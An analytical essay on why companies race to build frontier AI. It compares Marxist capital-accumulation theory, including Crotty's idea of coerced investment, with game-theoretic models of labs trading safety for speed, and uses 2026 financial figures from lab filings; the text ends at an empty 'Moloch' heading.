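# Capital accumulation as an explanation of the frontier AI race

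## The frontier AI race and the behaviour to be explained

The frontier AI race is the competition among a small number of companies to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. It took its present shape after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four American companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, but AI data centres account for much of the growth.

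Scholars disagree about what drives the race. Marxists and other critics of the technology industry attribute it to the pursuit of profit and monopoly and to pressure from investors. Game theorists attribute it to strategic rivalry, in which each company fears that a competitor will beat it and all of them share the risks of rushing.

### Labs, clouds, chipmakers and investors

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell access to their models by subscription or metered use, and they need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Some labs own very little of it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. The company rented computing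 capacity from other companies.

AI developers that rent computing capacity do so mostly from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Some companies are both developers and hyperscalers. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and also sells capacity to Anthropic, and Meta trains its own models. The hyperscalers in turn rely on chipmakers. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI companies use, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them. The Marxist writer Anne Alexander, in *The AI arms race*, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 90 per cent.

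A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Thousands of chips process text, images and other data, compare the model's predictions with the data, and adjust the parameters a little each time. The model is then trained further on chosen tasks. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report by Inside Privacy, a legal blog. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days if they never had to wait for data, but in practice they take a good deal longer.

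A lab pays for a model's training once, but the cost of running the model grows with use. The large upfront cost favours companies that can finance big projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this advantage accumulates: access to compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure.

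Revenue has not covered the labs' costs, so they also raise money from investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Many of the investors are also suppliers. A hyperscaler buys a stake in a lab, the lab spends much of the money on that hyperscaler's cloud, and the hyperscaler buys more chips from Nvidia, which holds stakes in labs too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes two blocs, with Microsoft behind OpenAI, and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic. The blocs were less distinct by October, when Anthropic owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion for compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

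The best measurements of this circularity come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) matches investment deals with supply relationships for 1,246 companies, from chip designers to application makers. Between 2021 and 2025, AI firms received 55.2 per cent of their investment from other AI firms. Deals in which the investor and the recipient also traded with each other made up 46.4 per cent of the value of all AI-to-AI deals. These shares are probably overestimates, because the researchers had to count the full value of a funding round even where an AI firm contributed only part of it.

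Frost and colleagues see ordinary commercial reasons for such deals. A supplier can observe how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, which an outside lender cannot. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* is more critical, arguing that the arrangement was profitable because high training costs made it seem that newcomers could not enter the market. On this reading, circular finance is partly a cause of the cost of compute, whereas on Frost and colleagues' reading it is a result.

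### Capital accumulation and surplus value

Capital accumulation is the reinvestment of profit to make more profit. In Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond the value of their wages. Suppose a company starts the year with $100. It spends $80 on machines and materials, which it uses up during the year, and $20 on wages. The workers produce goods worth $120. Of this, $80 is the value of the machines and materials, and $40 is value the workers added. Their wages account for $20 of the added value, and the other $20 is surplus value. If the owner spends the surplus on a holiday, the company starts the next year with $100 again. If the owner reinvests it, the company starts with $120 and, in the same proportions, ends with $144.

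Most economists reject Marx's premise that labour is the only source of new value. Much of the literature on AI and capital does not need this premise, because explanations based on investor pressure or monopoly require only that firms must earn a return.

The labs also fit the simple picture badly because some of them have had no profit to reinvest. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter. Accumulation here has to include the investment of money raised on the expectation of profit. Anthropic, by contrast, made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, on Tully's figures, which leave out share-based pay and a huge paper loss on convertible notes.

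Credit matters for the hyperscalers as well. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* argues that borrowing let them reach their present level of data-centre investment almost at once, when accumulated profits alone would have taken many years. Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026), another BIS study, supports part of this argument. It finds that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals finance a rising share of data-centre construction.

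### Eight race behaviours

A good explanation of the race should account for eight race behaviours, meaning things that the firms actually do.

1. Firms commit money to compute far ahead of revenue: Anthropic, with its $16.3 billion of half-year revenue, had signed contracts worth $630 billion by October 2026, and it cannot cancel 70 per cent of that sum, as Tully reports.
2. Labs release models early and shorten the testing that comes before release, a charge that the journalist Karen Hao brings against OpenAI in a book discussed by Jodi Dean, in *Missing from the Future*.
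3. Labs weaken their safety commitments and change their corporate forms: OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all dropped their opposition to military uses within a year of the start of 2024, according to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026).
4. Some firms design their products so that people use them for longer.
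5. Labs aim their research at replacing paid cognitive work, including their own, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads that company's core business plan as AI that improves AI.
6. Some firms keep their best models closed and sell access to them, while others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
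7. Executives appeal to national rivalry, as Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, did in January 2025 in a letter telling President Trump how America could "win the AI war", which Alexander discusses.
8. Labs sometimes slow down voluntarily, as happened in the autumn of 2026, although a delay may cost them customers and ground.

The evidence for these behaviours is uneven. Company filings document the spending, though the total depends on what one counts. Tully's $630 billion covers seven contracts, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Francis's (2026) personal tracker of AI deals, *Is there an AI bubble?*, gives $895 billion for all purchase commitments and leases in an amended version of the filing. Shortened testing is much harder to establish from outside, because one would need to know how long a lab would have tested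 without a close rival.

### Two families of explanation

Writers who explain the race by capital accumulation belong to several schools, and they do not agree with one another.

Marxist crisis theory is the oldest. If competition pushes the company with $100 in the earlier example to spend $90 on machines and only $10 on wages, and workers still produce twice the value of their wages, surplus value falls to $10 and the rate of profit drops from 20 to 10 per cent. Marx thought the rate of profit tends to fall this way as capitalist economies mechanise. The theory also holds that these economies tend towards overaccumulation, which an article from Queen's University describes as the point at which accumulated capital can no longer be used profitably. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* treats the AI boom as a case of this, citing rising capital intensity, uncertain returns,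 share prices that no longer reflect current profits, and growing dependence on credit. OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit that description, but Anthropic's 2026 margin fits it less well.

Labour-process theorists study how owners use machinery and organisation to control work and make it cheaper. They see AI models as a way to capture workers' skills and sell them back as a service. Alexander regards the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli's social history of AI as an important contribution to this kind of Marxist theory, but objects that it has too little on competition between capitalists and the role of states. This objection is especially relevant to the race, because a theory of why employers want to automate work does not yet explain why several labs are rushing to make that possible.

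Theorists of platforms and rent, such as Nick Srnicek (*Silicon Empires*), focus on companies that own what everyone else has to use. Monopoly rent is income above the normal return on production, earned by controlling a scarce asset that rivals cannot easily copy. On this view, a lab or a hyperscaler loses money now in order to own such an asset later.

Critical AI studies is a looser field that draws on sociology, communication research and the study of science and technology. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) describe a "Project of AI" through which financiers and well-funded companies build networks of wealth and power. They argue that these financiers and companies partly created the market for AI, and that debates about what AI is, or whether it is inevitable, distract critics from how they did so. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*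 (2025) also examines how venture capitalists' speculation feeds the push for general AI.

Accounts in this family disagree about how far the companies are rivals. Alexander considers the rising intensity of competition, between companies and between states, the industry's most striking feature. Vertesi and colleagues accept that companies are battling one another, but they also describe an entangled network whose builders create the impression of competition. The BIS figures partly support both views, since companies that finance and supply one another may still compete hard for customers. But the more the firms' interests merge, the less rivalry alone can explain their behaviour.

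The second family is game theory. Its models show how companies that would all prefer a slower race can still end up in a fast one, because none of them wants to slow down alone. This reasoning doesn't require the players to be capitalist firms, so governments or universities could end up in the same position.

### When one account explains a behaviour better

Most of the eight behaviours fit both families of explanation loosely, so they do little to show which is better. For example, a lab may rush a release to earn revenue or because it fears a rival, and the release looks the same from outside either way.

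One account explains a behaviour better than another if it derives what the other has to assume. Game theorists usually assume that players want a prize of a given size. A theorist of capital can try to show why the prize is worth that much to a company, and why the company cannot simply decline to compete for it. Critics of capitalism, in turn, often assume that a firm which slows down will lose, and a game theorist can work out when that is true.

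The better account should also predict differences between firms, business models or periods. If firms get people to use their products for longer because they sell attention, then companies that depend on advertising should do it more than companies that sell metered access to businesses, and a company should do it more after it starts selling advertisements. Rijo notes that Anthropic's filing contains no plan to sell advertisements, which makes the company a natural comparison case. A model in which identical players all want to be first predicts no such difference. An account that fits every outcome has the same flaw, so a critic who attributes a hasty release to greed and a delayed one to concern for a profitable reputation has not explained either release.

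Labs can also be compared by corporate form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect and remove the majority of the board. A company that the founders control will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz, but outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders. If shareholders' votes drove labs to race, Anthropic should race less than a lab whose investors can replace its managers. If it races just as hard, the pressure must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the contracts it cannot cancel, its need to raise more money, or its rivals' actions.

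## Racing as a strategic game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A game consists of its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. Payoffs can represent money or anything else a player cares about. A strategy is dominant if it gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, though they may all prefer a different outcome.

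*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which two labs can each build a very powerful AI or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If a lab builds, its AI may work, so that lab wins and the other loses, or it may cause a disaster that hits both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. The average payoffs then depend on how likely disaster is.

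| A lab's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if the risk of disaster is 5% | Payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Pause | 5 | −10 |
| Pause | Build | −14 | −26 |
| Build | Build | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5 per cent, building is the dominant strategy. A lab that builds gets 5 instead of 0 if its rival pauses, and −4.5 instead of −14 if its rival builds. Both labs therefore build and expect to lose 4.5, although each would be better off if both paused, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, each lab does best to match its rival. There are now two equilibria, one in which both labs pause and one in which both build, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

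With these payoffs, the change comes at a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the change would come at 1 per cent, and if the two were equal in size, at 50 per cent. A firm that counts only its own profits cannot lose more in a disaster than it is worth, so it may stay in a prisoner's dilemma at risks that would make a government want to stop.

### Cutting safety to finish first

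Formal work on the AI race starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

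Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At zero enmity, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of finishing first, but also the chance that its victory causes a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. More teams lower it because the added risk matters to a team only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals. More enmity lowers it because losing is worse. The table gives the probability of disaster that the model's formulas produce for a maximum capability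 of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because teams learn when they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough that the runner-up would not gain by cutting even further to overtake it. Closer races are therefore more dangerous. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 leaves the winner with a safety level of only 0.3.

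An extra team makes the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. Public information can also be safer than private information when the maximum capability and enmity are both low.

None of these teams wants a disaster. The writer Scott Alexander uses the name Moloch for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. In this model, the teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another afterwards, an assumption that much of the later work relaxes.

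### When the disaster hits everyone

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources makes the race safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and riskier when it is above.

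*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026), first circulated in December 2025, applies similar reasoning to deployment. Two players decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so. Suppose that the AI has an even chance of working, that deploying it costs 10, and that failure costs each player 100. The follower gets no share of the prize. Leading is better than following if the prize exceeds 20, because an even chance of winning it is then worth more than the cost of deployment. The cost of failure doesn't affect the choice, since both players bear it whoever deploys.

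However, the prize has to exceed 120 for the leader to expect an actual gain. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss to avoid coming second. If the loss from failure were 1,000, the region would run from 20 to 1,020. In this model, a worse catastrophe does not make the players more careful, and it widens the range of prizes for which they act against their own interest.

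The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the rival deploys anyway, with the same odds of failure. If restraint by one player could lead to restraint by both, the cost of failure would again affect the players' choices. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose players choose before the race is under way. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first, as in the 20 per cent column above. Whether AI companies face Tan's situation depends on whether they can still influence one another, an empirical question that neither model settles.

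Tan also considers a player that believes its own methods are safer than its rival's. This gives it an additional incentive to go first, equal to the harm from failure multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of failure. If the harm is 100 and the difference is ten percentage points, the incentive is 10. Such a player races harder the worse it thinks failure would be, even if it has no interest in profit. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though the players in the model are states.

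### Racing or pacing

Pacing means slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would do this without government intervention. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time that a disaster will permanently end their profits.

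A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, with its rival's. Suppose one more unit of its own capability adds 2 to the growth rate of its profit, one more unit of its rival's subtracts 1, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Each firm's profit then grows at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both keep to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases, which work out as follows in this example.

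- With a hazard below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. The faster growth is worth more to the firms than the danger costs them.
- With a hazard between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would prefer to pace together, but a firm that slows against a rival that always races gives up growth of 1 and reduces the danger only for a while.
- With a hazard above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because slowing down for a time pays even against a rival that always races.

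When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, a single "effective hazard" plays the same role. In the middle case, racing and slowing can give nearly equal results. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a rival that always races, a leader gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up.

In the low-hazard case, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so an agreement to slow down would cost them money. They count a disaster only as the end of their own profits and ignore everyone else's losses. Explaining such a race would take no special theory of rivalry, since any owner indifferent to outsiders' losses would want to go that fast.

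Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing. A higher discount rate, meaning that a firm gives less weight to later profits, favours racing. Secrecy also favours racing, because a firm that can develop a model internally can build a lead before its rival sees the model and responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the rival sees the model soon enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier, treats stopping as permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a definite point. If they find out slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm may also suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

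This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model information makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because of what the players learn and whether they can respond to it. A team that knows a rival's capability before making a single, final choice can judge how much to skimp on safety. A firm that sees a rival slow down, and still has time to act, has a reason to slow down too.

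### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

These models explain why firms might go too fast, but not by how much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) quantifies this in a model of a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to use for making models more capable. When the labs race, each uses 50 per cent, and the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same share for all three to maximise their combined payoff, the share would be 0.06 per cent, the period would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent.

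These outcomes differ for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality. A catastrophe destroys the stakes of all three labs, but each lab weighs only its own loss, so it counts a third of the damage its speed may do to the industry. The second is the contest for a commercial prize. Arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5. Under the common rule no lab gets ahead, so the prize gives labs no reason to hurry.

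Gan expresses the effect as a hurdle, the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a lab would accept another month of delay. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25 per cent, the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab, the hazard externality adds 0.5 percentage points and the contest adds 7.5, raising the hurdle to about 8.3 per cent.

Each force's share of the gap in catastrophe risk depends on which one Gan removes first, because the forces reinforce each other. For example, a lab that ignores two thirds of the damage is more easily tempted by the prize. The shares also depend on the risk at full speed, which Gan sets at 75 per cent, with 25 per cent as a cautious lower case.

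| Catastrophe risk at full speed | Risk under a common rule | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Contest's average share | Hazard externality's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.8% | 91% | 39% | 65% | 35% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 69% | 20% | 44% | 56% |

The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the 50 per cent research share. The model takes the racing speed as given and calculates how strong the contest would have to be to produce it, so it does not predict that labs will race at this speed. No contest, however strong, would produce that speed if the full-speed risk were below about 12 per cent or the takeoff were shorter than about 13 months.

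Gan attributes to the contest any speed that discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain. If labs were hurrying because their investors demanded growth, the calculation would therefore show a stronger contest. The 65 and 44 per cent are better read as the share left for all commercial pressures together than as a measurement of rivalry.

The model is more informative about what might slow a race. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the risk reduction that applying the rule to every lab would bring. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed. Immediate publication of every finding would slow it, because no lab could get ahead. Real open-weight releases fall well short of that, because labs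 publish late and keep some research private.

### A model with sellers and customers

Most of these games reduce the commercial side to a prize or a formula for profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the sale of AI in more detail. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses decide how much to spend on further safety training, then compete for consumers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice from the chatbot, cost the businesses money.

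Competition makes the travel agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so its gain is largely its rivals' loss. The provider may spend too little, because its work makes every customer's chatbot safer but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. It spends more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by use, since usage fees discourage customers from using the model and leave less profit to share.

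Tsoy thus derives a difference between business models from the pursuit of profit, which is not done in the race games above. This result also counts against the simplest critical account, in which competition for profit always erodes safety. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main version has a single provider, so there is no race to build better AI. Its accidents harm paying customers, who can demand protection, whereas the disasters in the other models mostly harm people who have no contract with a lab.

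### What the models take as given

All of these models take some quantities as given, including the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times the value that a lab keeps if it loses. Cutting the prize's share of the industry's value from a half to a quarter, with everything else the same, lowers the racing labs' risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

The number of rivals also matters. In Gan's model, labs put 11 per cent of their compute into research when there are two of them instead of three, and the maximum of 95 per cent when there are four. The model does not determine how many labs there are or who can afford to be one.

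Third, Gan sets the discount rate at 0.25 per cent a month, or 3 per cent a year. Impatience favours racing in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, so it matters whether a lab's owners are content with 3 per cent or want their money back much sooner.

The models also omit the source of the labs' money. Tan's players pay a fixed cost from an unspecified source. Fudenberg and Koh set the direct cost of development at zero. In Gan's model, the labs' final payoff excludes customer revenue, and compute doubles every six months whatever a lab does, so a lab that pauses has more compute when it resumes.

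Simplifications like these isolate one force. If development costs nothing, a firm cannot be slowing down to save money, so any pacing in equilibrium must come from the danger and from how the rival will respond. Leaving out customer revenue lets Gan measure the incentive to arrive early by itself. But the models cannot show what happens when the omitted forces change that incentive. Including revenue might slow Gan's labs, because they could earn more today by giving customers the compute that now goes to research. It might also speed them up, if customers moved to whichever lab had the better model. Either way, a lab that rents its compute under contracts it cannot cancel, as Anthropic does, would keep paying for it during a pause.

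## Competition as compulsion: Marx, coerced investment and Moloch

The race games model what rivals will risk to win a prize. Marx made a much older argument about ordinary production in *Capital Volume One* (1867), where he used the figures of an imaginary workshop to explain why a firm must keep changing its methods even when the change brings no lasting gain.

### The article that sells for a shilling

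In Marx's example, an hour's labour adds sixpence of value to a product, so a 12-hour day adds six shillings (a shilling is 12 pence). A worker makes 12 articles a day, adding sixpence to each. The materials and tools used for each article are worth another sixpence, so it sells for a shilling. The capitalist takes in 12 shillings a day, spends six on materials and tools and five on the worker's wage, and keeps a surplus of one.

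One capitalist then finds a way to make 24 articles in a day. The day's labour still adds six shillings, but this is now spread over twice as many articles, so each contains only threepence of labour and has a value of ninepence. The market price does not drop to ninepence at once, because in Marx's theory it depends on the labour that producers typically need, and most still need the old amount. The innovator could still charge a shilling, but to sell twice as many articles it has to undercut its rivals. Marx supposes that it charges tenpence.

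| Producer | Articles a day | Price (pence) | Sales (shillings) | Materials and tools (shillings) | Wage (shillings) | Surplus (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before the change | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The innovator | 24 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| A rival that keeps the old method | 12 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Anyone, once all have changed | 24 | 9 | 18 | 12 | 5 | 1 |

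Marx works out the innovator's position in detail, and the last two rows follow from his figures if a rival has to match the price of tenpence. The new method earns the innovator two extra shillings a day, while a producer that keeps the old method loses a shilling a day and will eventually close. This pressure to adopt the new method is what Marx means by a coercive law of competition. Once all producers have switched, the price falls to ninepence and the surplus goes back to one shilling. A capitalist who wants more needs a further improvement, and the sequence starts again.

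The producers end up no richer, and their return on the day's outlay falls from about 9 per cent to about 6, because each now spends 17 shillings a day instead of 11 to obtain the same surplus. (Marx's theory of a falling rate of profit builds on changes of this kind.) The exception is when the cheaper article is something workers live on, such as shirts. Employers can then pay less for the same standard of living, whether or not the capitalists who cheapened the article intended this. In Marx's example, the wage falls from five shillings to three, which raises every employer's surplus from one shilling to three.

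The mechanism requires only that prices follow the typical producer's costs, not that the labour theory of value is true. A firm with lower costs then earns more until the others catch up. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train or run a model of a given quality is in much the same position.

Catching up has to take some time, however. If rivals could copy a new method the day it appeared, nobody would earn the extra shillings or have a reason to pay for finding it. Immediate publication would slow the labs in Gan's model for the same reason. A longer delay makes the prize larger but postpones the next round.

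### Why a losing firm stays and invests

A capitalist who could sell the workshop for what it cost could escape these pressures by moving the money to another trade. James Crotty, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, built his account of competition around firms that cannot recover their investment this way.

In the 1980s, American manufacturers facing new foreign competition borrowed heavily to invest in cost-cutting machinery while their profits were collapsing, though the usual theories predicted that they would cut back. In *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory*, Crotty (1993) called this coerced investment and tried to explain it by combining Marx's view of competition with Keynes's view that the future is unknowable.

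The fullest statement is Crotty's *Slow Growth, Destructive Competition, and Low Road Labor Relations* (2000). It concerns industries such as cars, steel, aircraft and semiconductors, where a firm must spend a great deal before it sells anything, much of which it cannot recover, and fairly little on each extra unit. Crotty cites a study of the American aerospace industry in which capital that left the sector sold for a third of its estimated replacement cost. A firm that expects to lose two thirds of its capital by leaving will put up with very poor profits first, because it is rational to stay even when the price covers only a third of the cost of its assets.

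Uncertainty also keeps the other firms from leaving. Nobody knows which firms will lose, and the survivors can expect high profits once enough rivals have gone. If the losers were known in advance, they would leave early and save what they could. Instead most firms stay, and those that stay have to invest to match their rivals' costs and quality and to have spare capacity in case of a price war. Crotty describes the result as individually rational and collectively destructive.

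New technology makes this worse when it arrives in quick succession. Crotty, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, argues that a new machine is usually one in a series of improvements, and that a sensible industry would skip some of them. Firms that have an understanding with one another can wait until the last machine has paid for itself before buying a better one, but firms in fierce competition have to buy every one, because any firm that skips a generation loses customers to those that did not. Crotty is describing factory equipment, but successive generations of chips and AI models fit the description closely.

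A frontier lab cannot recover most of the value of its trained models once a better one appears. Anthropic owns few machines, but the contracts it cannot cancel tie it down as a steel mill ties down its owner. A hyperscaler is probably freer, since it can rent a data centre to someone else for as long as demand for compute holds up. Crotty's theory therefore predicts that a lab with long contracts will find it harder to drop out of the race than a hyperscaler with the same amount at stake.

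Crotty and Goldstein (1992), in *The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility and Competitive Regime Shifts on Investment*, put the idea into a formal model. Managers want their firm to grow, but they also want to keep control of it, which they lose if it cannot pay its lenders and shareholders. They invest until further growth is no longer worth the added risk of losing control. In ordinary times, fiercer competition makes them invest less, because it lowers profits and makes debts harder to service.

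In the model, the firm must also keep a minimum margin between its rivals' price and its own costs, or it will lose the market share it needs to survive later attacks. When competition pushes the margin below this minimum, the managers borrow and invest heavily to cut costs, even though profits are falling. Crotty and Goldstein report that regressions on American manufacturing from 1954 to 1988 strongly support the theory. The test is easy to pass, because the theory allows competition to raise or lower total investment, and the regressions let the effect of competition differ between periods.

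In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described something like the danger in this trade-off. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports him saying that if the company bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue but took in $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. By October, Anthropic had signed contracts worth $630 billion. Rivals may have pushed it past the limit it had in mind, or growing demand may have raised that limit. The contract totals are consistent with either explanation.

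### Two firms worth 100 each

Suppose two firms each own a business worth 100, and building AI costs 30. If only one firm builds it, that firm takes customers worth 50 from the other. If both build it, neither takes any customers.

| A firm's choice | Its rival's choice | Value of the firm | Left for its owners if it owes lenders 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | Do not build | 100 | 40 |
| Build | Do not build | 120 | 60 |
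| Do not build | Build | 50 | 0 |
| Build | Build | 70 | 10 |

Building is the dominant strategy because it gives a firm 120 instead of 100 if the rival holds back, and 70 instead of 50 if the rival builds. Both firms therefore build, each spending 30 and ending with 70. Each is 20 better off than if it alone had held back, even though the investment is a total loss when measured only by new sales.

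Crotty's point about leaving can now be put in numbers. A firm that sold its assets for a third of their value would get about 33, which is less than it would keep by staying, even without building. If it could sell them for the full 100, it would do better to leave than to stay and end with 70. Firms are therefore trapped only if their capital cannot move. The trap also depends on the cost of building. If building cost 60, neither firm would build, because each would spend more than the 50 it could win or save.

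Debt changes what is at stake but not the choice. If a firm owes 60 and does not build when its rival does, it is worth less than its debt, so its lenders take it over. If it builds too, its owners keep it, but it is worth only 10 more than it owes. A second round on the same terms would leave each firm worth 40, and both would be insolvent. Crotty and Goldstein likewise warn that coerced investment by real companies can delay a crisis while making a later one worse.

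The example leaves out new customers. If building also brought each firm new business worth 40, both would end with 110, and the spending would be worth making even without a rival. Investment is coerced only if the firms would be better off had none of them made it. By that test the evidence on AI is mixed. Anthropic's operating profit in the first half of 2026 looks like the result of new business. OpenAI's heavy losses in 2025 could be either spending needed just to keep its position or early investment in a market that will become profitable later.

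The example also assumes that both firms have something to lose. A newcomer without a business loses nothing by staying out, so it isn't coerced into investing. It would build only to gain the 50 it might take from someone else. Coerced investment could explain why Alphabet, with a search business to protect, would respond to ChatGPT, but not why OpenAI entered the market.

### Moloch

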